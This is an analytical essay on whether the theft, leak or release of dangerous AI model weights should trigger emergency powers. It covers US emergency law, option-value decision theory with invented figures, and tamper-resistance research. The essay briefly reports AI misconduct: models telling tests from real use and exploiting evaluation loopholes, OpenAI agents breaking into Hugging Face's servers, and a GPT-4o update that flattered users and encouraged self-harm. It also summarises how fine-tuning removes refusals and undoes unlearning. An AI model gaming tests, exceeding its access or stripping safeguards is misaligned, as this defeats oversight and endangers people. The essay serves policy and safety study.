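# Irreversible Spread of AI Model Weights as a Trigger for Emergency Action Before Harm

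## Model weights, emergencies and the three possible triggers

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Its developer produces these numbers by training the model, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Some models have a dangerous capability, meaning they could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. If someone copies the weights of such a model and nobody has yet come to harm, is that already an emergency? An emergency here means a situation in which a government may use powers that the law otherwise withholds from it.

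### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

The CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. In rough outline, the developer trains the model by feeding it text in fragments called tokens (four tokens make about three English words). The model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and saves the weights to a file. To run the model, a computer passes a user's text through the weights to get one token of the reply, then repeats the process for each token that follows.

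Training a model takes far more computation than using it to write a reply. Engineers' rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while generating text takes about two per weight for each token produced. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. A thousand-word reply takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁵. The training run uses as much computation as about 45 billion such replies, and a person who copies the weights avoids all of it.

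RAND (2024), an American research organisation, expressed the same gap in dollars. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for every thousand tokens a finished model processes. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are two years old and the models are older still, so they are useful only for showing the proportion.

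Running a copied model still costs money. RAND estimated that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) take up terabytes, so running them requires a bank of specialised processors with enough memory to hold them. A state, a company or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent these processors, but a hobbyist with a laptop could not run the largest models. The holder also needs to know the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but RAND thought this was harder to keep secret than the weights and that an attacker might infer it from them.

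Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can use it without the developer's supervision. As long as only the developer has the weights, users reach the model over the internet, and every request passes through the company's computers, where the company can log it, refuse it or close the account. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News, it banned and reported the accounts, which it could do because it could see how they were being used. A person running a copy on private hardware has no account to close, and can retrain the copy to stop refusing requests. A shutdown mechanism wouldn't help much either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026 that WLRN summarises in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would require developers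 to maintain methods of suspending their advanced systems, but a switch in the developer's data centre can't stop a copy running in someone else's. This is why RAND called one earlier escape of weights, and arguably a second, irreversible.

### Theft, leak and open release

Proliferation, the spread of weights to people outside the developer's control, can happen through theft, a leak or open release. These routes differ in whether the developer consented, how many people get a copy, and whether anyone else can tell that the weights have spread.

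In a theft, an outsider breaks into the network and takes the weights, or an employee with a legitimate login takes them without permission. At first there is typically one new holder, and a state or criminal group that has gone to this trouble has good reason not to share the weights or reveal the theft. The developer may not know for weeks, and the government finds out only if the developer notices and reports it, or if an intelligence service learns of it by other means. The large size of the file helps somewhat, and RAND counted on it to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

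In a leak, the developer gives the weights to a limited group, such as research partners or a firm that hosts the model, and someone in the group releases them without permission. If the copy is posted on a public file-sharing site, the number of holders can quickly grow from a few dozen to an unknown number. The public can see the posting, but usually nobody knows who downloaded the weights before anyone objected. To a government, a private leak from one permitted holder to one outsider looks much more like a theft.

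In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download, so there is nothing to detect, and the date may be known in advance. RAND concluded that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any security value. Unlike theft, open release is a common and mostly lawful practice, and its defenders have reasonable arguments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another technology company. Hugging Face used open models in its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging that the risks were "real and distinct".

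Routes that put the model in more hands tend to be easier to detect. The number of copies alone is a poor way to rank the routes, because one copy held by a hostile intelligence service may be worse than ten thousand held by graduate students. A single stolen copy may also lead to more, since the thief can sell the weights or post them.

### One model, three dates

A rule for emergency action needs an event that triggers it. A *capability trigger* starts emergency action when a model is found to have a dangerous capability. A *proliferation trigger* starts it only when the weights of such a model leave their developer's control, and a *harm trigger* starts it only after damage has occurred.

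Suppose a company finishes training a model early in 2027. On 15 March its testers find that the model can plan and carry out attacks on hospital networks with very little human help. The company keeps the weights in its own data centres and sells supervised access. On 10 May an intruder copies the weights. The company's security staff find traces of the theft on 2 June and tell the government the same day. On 20 September somebody uses a copy to shut down the computers of several hospitals, and patients die.

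A capability trigger goes off on 15 March, when everyone who can run the model still goes through one company, which a government can find and give orders to. A proliferation trigger goes off on 2 June. At least one copy of the weights left the company's control 23 days earlier, but the trigger can't go off until someone notices. A harm trigger goes off on 20 September. A proliferation trigger therefore allows action 110 days earlier than a harm trigger, but 79 days later than a capability trigger.

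The example favors the proliferation trigger in one respect, because the tests came first and were right. This trigger requires a finding that the model is dangerous, made on date C, and a finding that its weights are out, made on date P. Let H be the date of the first harm. The capability trigger goes off at C, the harm trigger at H, and the proliferation trigger at the later of C and P. If the company's testers had missed the capability and outside researchers had discovered it on 1 August in a copy the thief had posted, the proliferation trigger would have gone off that day, almost twelve weeks after the copying. If either finding comes after H, the proliferation trigger is no faster than waiting for harm. If the thief never uses the model, H never arrives, and people will argue for years about whether the emergency of 2 June was a narrow escape or a false alarm.

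If the weights had been openly released on 10 May, there would have been no detection gap, and the trigger would have been met that day. Officials might have known the date in advance and faced the awkward question of whether to act on the announcement or wait for the release.

All three triggers respond to what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A capability trigger accepts more risk of acting too early, and a harm trigger accepts more risk of acting too late. A spread trigger is attractive because it rests partly on an actual event, the spread of model weights, whereas a capability trigger rests on test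 results alone.

The proliferation trigger still requires someone to have judged the model dangerous, though, and that judgement is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before deployment. Test results are also often inconclusive. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The drafters of any such rule would have to decide whether failing to rule out a danger is enough to make the loss of the weights an emergency, and their decision may well determine how often the rule is triggered.

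### What a declaration does in American law

In the United States, the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the legal form of a national emergency. Congress passed it after committee investigations found that the country had been under a state of emergency for more than forty years. Under the Act, only the President can declare a national emergency. He must send the proclamation to Congress at once and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

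The declaration restricts no one by itself, but it lets the President use emergency powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, once he names the provisions he is relying on. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service study, puts the number of such statutes at 117. What a declaration would allow in an AI emergency therefore depends on which of these statutes fits.

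An emergency lapses after a year unless the President gives notice in the ninety days before the anniversary that it will continue. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution. Each House is supposed to meet every six months to consider such a vote. In practice these limits are weak. Casey and colleagues found that emergencies under the statute they studied often last nearly a decade, and that until 2023 Congress had never tried to end one.

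That statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), is the one Presidents use most. Its opening section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Using the Act against a new threat requires a new declaration of national emergency.

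Neither the National Emergencies Act nor IEEPA requires that anyone be hurt before a president declares an emergency. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and IEEPA requires a threat, which presidents have taken to include harm that has not yet happened. For example, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) invoked IEEPA in August over foreign-made grid equipment. Raw Story reported in *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026) that this equipment could leave the power system open to sabotage.

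The requirement of a foreign source is the harder condition to meet, and whether a route of proliferation meets it has little to do with how dangerous that route is. Theft by a foreign intelligence service easily meets it, and on its face so does the open release of a dangerous model by a foreign company. The case is more difficult when an employee in California posts the weights online or an American company publishes its own model. A President could point to the foreigners who download the file, but a court might well think that the threat began in the United States.

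IEEPA is also limited in scope. It gives the President powers including those to "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", but they apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest, and to dealings in such property. An order to a wholly American developer to stop training its next model does not obviously fall within that scope. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority added that the Court's reluctance to find sweeping powers in vague wording applies to emergency statutes too; the other three thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. An attempt to stretch the Act to cover model weights would probably be challenged in court, since, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes, judges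 can review the legality of what a President does with emergency powers.

People often use the word "emergency" without meaning any of this. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a floor speech, covered in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, but this brought no powers into force because a senator cannot declare one. A declaration also differs from an *emergency order*, which is a binding government order under special powers that suspends or restricts an activity. A President can declare an emergency without issuing such an order, and Congress can let an official issue one without a presidential declaration. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That bill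 is still a proposal, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain under divided government.

A *reporting duty* is much more limited: it is a legal duty to tell an authority that something has happened. The FRONTIER Act also contains one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists the reporting of safety incidents among the Act's requirements for companies that train frontier models. The duty does not restrict anyone's use of a model. In the imagined case, it would require the company to notify the government on 2 June, but what the government could do next would depend on its powers under other laws.

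## The decision theory of acting when an option is lost

When the imagined company reports its theft on 2 June, nobody has come to harm, and the government has to judge whether the benefits of declaring an emergency outweigh the drawbacks. Since the 1970s, economists have studied choices in which one option is permanent, its consequences are uncertain, and people will know more about them later. They mostly had forests and wild land in mind. Their work gives a government a good reason to act before harm occurs. But this reason applies mainly while the company still has the only copies, which weakens the case for using proliferation as the trigger.

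### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined officials who must either keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. Logging it this year would destroy it for good, but if they keep it, they can still log it next year, when they will know more about what the timber and the forest are worth. Keeping the forest therefore has a value beyond the recreation it provides this year, because the officials can use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*. The "quasi" distinguishes it from another kind of option value, which depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value does not depend on that dislike, so even an official who cares only about average results should count it.

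Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the argument out for two periods. Let 0 stand for keeping the land as it is and 1 for developing it. B₁(0) and B₁(1) are the benefits of each in the first period. B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the benefits in the second, where θ is whatever nobody knows yet. E[…] means the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Development in the first period settles the second as well, so it is worth

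B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Officials who wait, and who will learn θ before they choose again, can pick whichever use turns out better. For them waiting is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Officials who wait but expect to learn nothing must pick one use on average figures, so for them waiting is worth only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value (QOV) is what learning adds to the value of waiting:

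QOV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

It is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the answer can do at least as well as someone who chooses before.

A company can use the same calculation to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing now brings a benefit of 5 this year. Next year, the published model brings a further 20 if it is harmless but a loss of 60 if it is dangerous, and the probability that it is dangerous is 0.2. An unpublished model brings nothing. The expected value of having the model out next year is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4, so publishing now is worth 9 and publishing next year is worth only 4. A company that ignores the chance to learn more therefore publishes now. But if testers will know by next year whether the model is dangerous, the company can wait and publish it only if it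 is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. The quasi-option value is 16 − 4 = 12, which exceeds the benefit of 5 lost by waiting, so the company does better to wait.

A positive quasi-option value isn't always enough to justify waiting. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the full rule, which is that the permanent step should be taken now only if its net benefit, compared with never taking it, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being free to take the step later without having learned anything. In the example, the net benefit of publishing now is 9, which is less than 12 + 4, so the company should wait. If publication brought 15 this year instead of 5, its net benefit would be 19, and the company should publish at once, although the quasi-option value would still be 12.

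Traeger also corrects a confusion that matters when people cite "option value" in arguments about emergencies. Fisher had said that quasi-option value is equivalent to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described in business investment. Building on work by Mensink and Requate, Traeger shows that Dixit and Pindyck's measure is a net one, only the gain from waiting over the best choice available without waiting. For the company, that gain is 7 (16 less 9) when the first-year benefit is 5, and zero when the benefit is 15. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that waiting is right.

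Claude Henry reached a similar result in 1974, the irreversibility effect, which holds that someone who expects better information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), where people made a portfolio decision and then an investment decision. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits, and it can fail outside those conditions. It therefore applies less surely to government restrictions, which come in degrees, than to publishing weights, which is close to all-or-nothing.

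The value of waiting also depends on where new information comes from. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn more as a necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Delay gains nothing if nobody will know more next year. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive with time, whatever officials decided about the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considered the opposite case, where only the permanent step yields information, and showed that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. Charlier's example was the release of genetically modified organisms. A defender of open release could make the same argument about weights, since thousands of outsiders may find dangers that the developer's testers missed. The argument is less persuasive where the developer can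 give outside testers supervised access, because they can then learn much of the same without anyone publishing the weights.

### After the permanent step

Quasi-option value exists only while a choice is still open. In Traeger's algebra, once a decision maker has taken the permanent step, learning doesn't change the expected value, because no choice remains for the information to improve. If the company publishes at once and its testers discover the danger a year later, the company still suffers the loss of 60.

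A government on 2 June is in much the same position. Nobody can recall the weights, which was an excellent reason to guard them in May but is a poor reason for emergency orders in June, since the orders won't bring them back. The orders have to be justified by what people can still influence, such as whether the thief's single copy becomes ten thousand, whether hospitals repair their networks in time, and whether the company guards its next model better. Some of these also involve permanent steps. For example, someone could still post the stolen weights publicly, and preventing that keeps an option open. A government may therefore have more left to protect after a theft than after an open release of the same model, even though a thief is more likely to intend harm.

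American law on irreversible harm also tends to intervene before the permanent act, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used option theory to explain why it should. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an option to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the National Environmental Policy Act as an example. Before a federal agency builds a road through wild land, it must publish a statement that covers "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", and courts have insisted that the statement come early enough to affect the decision.

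Preliminary injunctions, court orders that halt an activity while a case continues, follow a similar logic. The plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely without the order and that the harm is serious. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precautionary principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A government that declares an emergency after a theft is instead trying to lower the chance of harm from copies that already exist.

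### Three triggers in one worked example

How much that is worth depends on numbers nobody has, but invented ones can show which quantities matter. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units and emergency action is a loss of 10. A company has a model with a dangerous capability. The weights spread with probability 0.2 if the government leaves the company alone, and 0.05 if it acts in response to the capability. After spread, the probability of catastrophe is 0.10, or 0.06 if the government responds. Without spread it is 0.01, since someone might still misuse the model through the company's own service. A government that acts in response to the capability incurs the loss of 10 only once, because its measures also serve as the response if the weights spread anyway.

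Leaving aside whatever the government spends after a catastrophe, the expected costs are:

- capability trigger: 10 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 10 = 22.5
- proliferation trigger: 0.2 × (10 + 60) + 0.8 × 10 = 22
- harm trigger: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28

The 60, for instance, is the loss of 1,000 times the probability of 0.06. Two changes to the assumptions produce quite different rankings.

| Assumptions | Capability trigger | Proliferation trigger | Harm trigger |
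|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 22.5 | 22 | 28 |
| Spread has probability 0.3, cut to 0.075 by early action | 23.75 | 28 | 37 |
| Original case, but a response after spread achieves nothing | 24.5 | 30 | 28 |

In the original case the proliferation trigger is better by half a unit, which is effectively a tie. Under a capability trigger the government spends 10 on every dangerous model. Under a proliferation trigger it spends 10 only in the one case in five where the weights spread, an average of 2. The capability trigger therefore costs 8 more, but it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe from 20 to 12.5, a gain of 7.5. If the weights are harder to guard, as in the middle row, the capability trigger is clearly better. If it prevents three-quarters of spreads whatever the probability of spread, the two triggers break even when that probability is about 0.21.

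The bottom row matters more for an emergency that starts after the loss of the weights, because there the proliferation trigger is worse than waiting for harm. The condition is easy to derive. Write K for the cost of emergency action and L for the loss in a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe after spread if the government does nothing, and r the probability if it responds. When the weights don't spread, the proliferation and harm triggers cost the same. When they do, a government that responds expects to lose K + rL and a government that waits expects to lose pL. Responding is better if K + rL < pL, or

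K < (p − r)L.

Acting is justified only if it costs less than the fall in risk times the loss. In the original case the fall in risk is 0.04, so the expected benefit is 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, four times the cost of acting. If the response achieves nothing, r equals p, the expected benefit is zero, and the government has wasted its 10. With these figures, a response has to bring the risk below 0.09 to be worth more than it costs. The probability of spread no longer appears in the condition, so neither the likelihood of a theft nor its permanence can justify the spending without a response that works. Whether governments have one depends on what they can order after the weights are out.

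A similar comparison shows when a government should act earlier. Let s be the probability of spread if the government leaves the company alone, s′ the probability if it acts on capability, and q the probability of catastrophe without spread. The capability trigger beats the proliferation trigger if

(1 − s)K < (s − s′)(r − q)L.

The left side is the extra spending from acting on every dangerous model. The right side is the average number of spreads prevented, times the extra danger each one brings even when the government responds. A weak response raises r, which strengthens the case for acting on capability. People who think nothing useful can be done after a leak should therefore want an earlier trigger, and they have no reason to want an emergency declared when the leak happens.

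The example favours both triggers by assuming that the government hears of every spread in time and that the tests are right. If the government hears of only half, the proliferation trigger's expected cost rises to 25, which is worse than acting on capability as long as the early measures are in force without an alarm. If the tests wrongly flag one harmless model for every dangerous one, and the harmless models' weights spread just as often, the expected cost per dangerous model is 32.5 for the capability trigger, 24 for the proliferation trigger and still 28 for waiting for harm. Waiting for the weights to spread avoids most of the cost of false alarms, which is probably its main attraction for officials who distrust the tests.

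### Barnett's case for acting before training

A capability trigger may itself come too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Four of the fifteen are reversible, such as states refusing international inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing AI chips. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including both the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

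Development gets the same rating as release because Barnett thinks nobody can verify deletion. Developers train a frontier model as many copies on many chips and save intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy. A developer could keep a secret copy more easily than any outsider could steal one. Even a country that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to its rivals.

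A government that can't rely on deletion has to control how the model is used, which is much harder than controlling training. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. He concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

The equal ratings hide a difference that matters for emergencies. Barnett's problem is how to convince foreign governments that a model no longer exists. A government that wants to keep a model inside one company under its own jurisdiction has an easier task. He accepts that the creation of such a model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's computers and a watch for stolen weights, which is in effect a capability trigger. He also accepts that authorities might stop further copying when only a limited group has the weights, though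 confirming that they had succeeded would be extremely difficult.

His category of dangerous models is also wide, covering models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build one that would, and models that someone could modify into either. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, without probabilities or costs, so they can't replace the invented figures in the worked example.

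Barnett argues for acting so early because there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it, and governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. But the same ignorance makes false alarms more likely, because a government that acts before training has no test results for the model. The measures he wants now are milder than the conclusion suggests: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, making companies report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. He says these do not amount to a halt and would cost relatively little. Option theory supports them better than it supports an immediate ban on training, because they leave that larger decision open for a small expense now.

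### Emergency measures can be hard to reverse

Sunstein raises a difficulty for every argument of this kind, which is that irreversibility "might well lie on all sides". A country that burns less coal to slow climate change may build nuclear plants, which carry irreversible risks of their own. Companies can't recover the money they spend complying with a rule. Even a delay is permanent in one sense, because if an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have.

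The same is true of suspending an AI model. If the model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year sooner, some patients will die during that year, and lifting the suspension later won't help them. A country that stops alone may lose a technical lead that it never regains. Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergencies they were granted for, as the decade-long emergencies under IEEPA suggest. Barnett says governments need largely the same machinery to steer AI development as to halt it. He sees this as a reason to build the machinery, but a critic could fairly reply that a government that builds it for one emergency will have it available for others.

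In the worked example, these lasting downsides count toward K. With the original probabilities, the proliferation trigger is better than waiting for harm if K is below 40, and the capability trigger is better than waiting if K is below 15.5. The capability trigger beats the proliferation trigger only if K is below about 9.4. The objection applies most strongly to emergencies declared early. Under a capability trigger, the government risks entrenching its powers every time it finds a dangerous model, while under a proliferation trigger it takes that risk in one case out of five.

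Still, a government cannot reverse a leak, but it has some control over how reversible its own measures are. It can write an order that expires after sixty days, or one that makes a company guard its weights more closely without stopping anyone from using the model. The objection is therefore only partly an argument for delay, and partly one for narrow orders. Sunstein himself thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify irreversible spending to reduce it, rather than waiting to learn more. But he could draw on decades of estimates of those losses, and nobody has comparable estimates for stolen model weights.

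### Acting on an attempt

A government could also act after a model is found to be dangerous but before its weights spread, when somebody is about to take or publish them. An announced open release is the simplest case, because the developer still has the only copies, officials know the date, and all of the quasi-option value remains. A court acts at a similar point when it grants a preliminary injunction on evidence that irreparable harm is likely.

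Theft is harder, because the government has to decide what counts as an attempt. Large companies face attempted intrusions constantly, and a rule that treated each one as an emergency would soon work much like a capability trigger. A more workable rule might require evidence that an intruder had reached the systems that hold the weights, or that an employee had begun to copy the weights.

Some more invented figures illustrate how much such a rule could help. Suppose the government gets a warning about 30 per cent of dangerous models. Without action, 40 per cent of these warnings would be followed by spread, which gives an overall probability of 0.12. Spread without warning adds another 0.08. If acting on a warning prevents three-quarters of the spreads that would otherwise follow, the total probability of spread falls to 0.11. The government acts in 38 per cent of cases, including its responses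 to spreads that came without warning, and the expected cost is 3.8 + 6.6 + 8.9 = 19.3. That is lower than for any of the three triggers in the original case. The rule would still have a lower expected cost than the proliferation trigger even if about four in five warnings were false.

The advantage of acting on a warning depends on speed, however. An intruder already inside the network may need only hours, and if acting on a warning prevents only a quarter of the spreads, the expected cost rises to 22.3, slightly worse than waiting for the weights to get out. In the case of open release, a developer who knows that an announcement will bring an emergency order can publish unannounced, so the rule would need a legal duty to give notice, with a penalty large enough to deter violations. In the case of theft, the government would depend on the company's own alarms and its willingness to report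 them within hours.

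## Experiments on whether released weights can be made safe

The case for declaring an emergency when weights escape depends on the loss being irreversible. This means that nobody can recall the copies, nobody can keep the model's safeguards in place once outsiders hold the weights, and the developer can't force holders to install a later fix. The claims about recall and fixes follow almost directly from the fact that weights are a file. The claim about safeguards has to be tested by experiment, and researchers have spent several years trying to disprove it, since a model that stayed harmless in anyone's hands could spread without much danger.

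### Recall and later fixes

Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users. More determined people can look for a copy posted elsewhere or use one they saved earlier, so a takedown works best against the people who were least likely to do serious harm. If the weights were stolen, there may be no public copy to take down.

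*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to illustrate why open models are hard to fix after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it published that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but anyone with the old one could keep using it.

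Developers cannot force holders of a public model to install fixes. This matters less for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because many holders would willingly install a fix for a fault that troubled them. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, but a company that has lost control of its weights can still repair the version it runs on its own servers.

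### Safeguards added after training

Developers of closed models rely partly on separate programs that read requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. These programs are not part of the weights, so someone who steals the weights may never get the programs, and someone who downloads the programs with an open model can leave them off. The only safeguards in the weights themselves are those added by training, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

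Anyone who has the weights can change that tendency by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge rather than just refuse to share it. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that other researchers had reversed such unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

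Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the broadest comparison. They subjected 21 open models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences built in, to nine kinds of tampering, and searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against each.

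This is strong evidence that refusals don't last, at least in small models, since most of those tested had no more than 8 billion weights. It is weaker evidence of danger, because a model that doesn't refuse to help with a weapon can still lack useful information about it. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

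The most encouraging recent result for this kind of defence comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team mostly from Tsinghua University. Its method, PATCHER, starts with a simulated attack. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples for many steps, then subtract the original weights θ from the altered ones. The difference, δ, is the total shift that the attack caused. They then train the original model to make this quantity small:

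α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ)

L measures how far the model's replies are from safe ones, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The model so learns to reply safely both as it is and after a shift of δ. Finding a new δ for every step of the defence would take too much computation, so the researchers reuse each one for a while before replacing it.

The experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights. After harmful fine-tuning, a version with ordinary safety training complied with 56.0 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, and the PATCHER version with 18.2 per cent. The paper's headline reductions, of 53 to 68 per cent on three benchmarks, all come from attacks with a single set of harmful examples. With a different set, PATCHER reduced compliance on the same benchmark only from 76.1 to 71.4 per cent. TAR, an older defence also designed to withstand fine-tuning, did worse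 than ordinary safety training in every comparison.

PATCHER also shows why the defender is at a disadvantage. The defender must decide before release how many attack steps to simulate, whereas the attacker decides afterwards how many to take. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the limit on the error in the defender's training signal loosens as the attack gets longer, and loosens further once the attack takes more steps than the defender simulated. The analysis therefore gives no assurance that the defence will hold against a longer attack, though it doesn't prove that the defence will fail.

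### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only which documents they left out. A program checked every document against a list of terms related to biological threats and flagged any that contained at least two of them. Under the strictest filter, the researchers dropped all the flagged documents, which made up between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. Under a milder one, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

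The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. A model can score 46 per cent on the standard set by always picking the longest answer, whereas blind guessing among four options would score 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

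The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected after training. Those models were protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a dangerous topic comes up. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia text. The same text did not affect the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

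However, a filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, so an attacker could make up for the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a library or search engine. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage has less need of the model. This argument is more convincing when one document contains the answer than when the difficulty lies in combining many.

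It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the models governments worry about. The filtered models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and they lacked the further training that makes a chatbot. OpenAI had less success when it filtered gpt-oss. It removed hazardous biological text and roughly halved the share of several biology collections in the training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction in biology data. Halving a collection probably leaves a large model plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success depends on how developers do it.

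### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, and it then refused almost none while keeping its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and, with access to a web browser, in biology.

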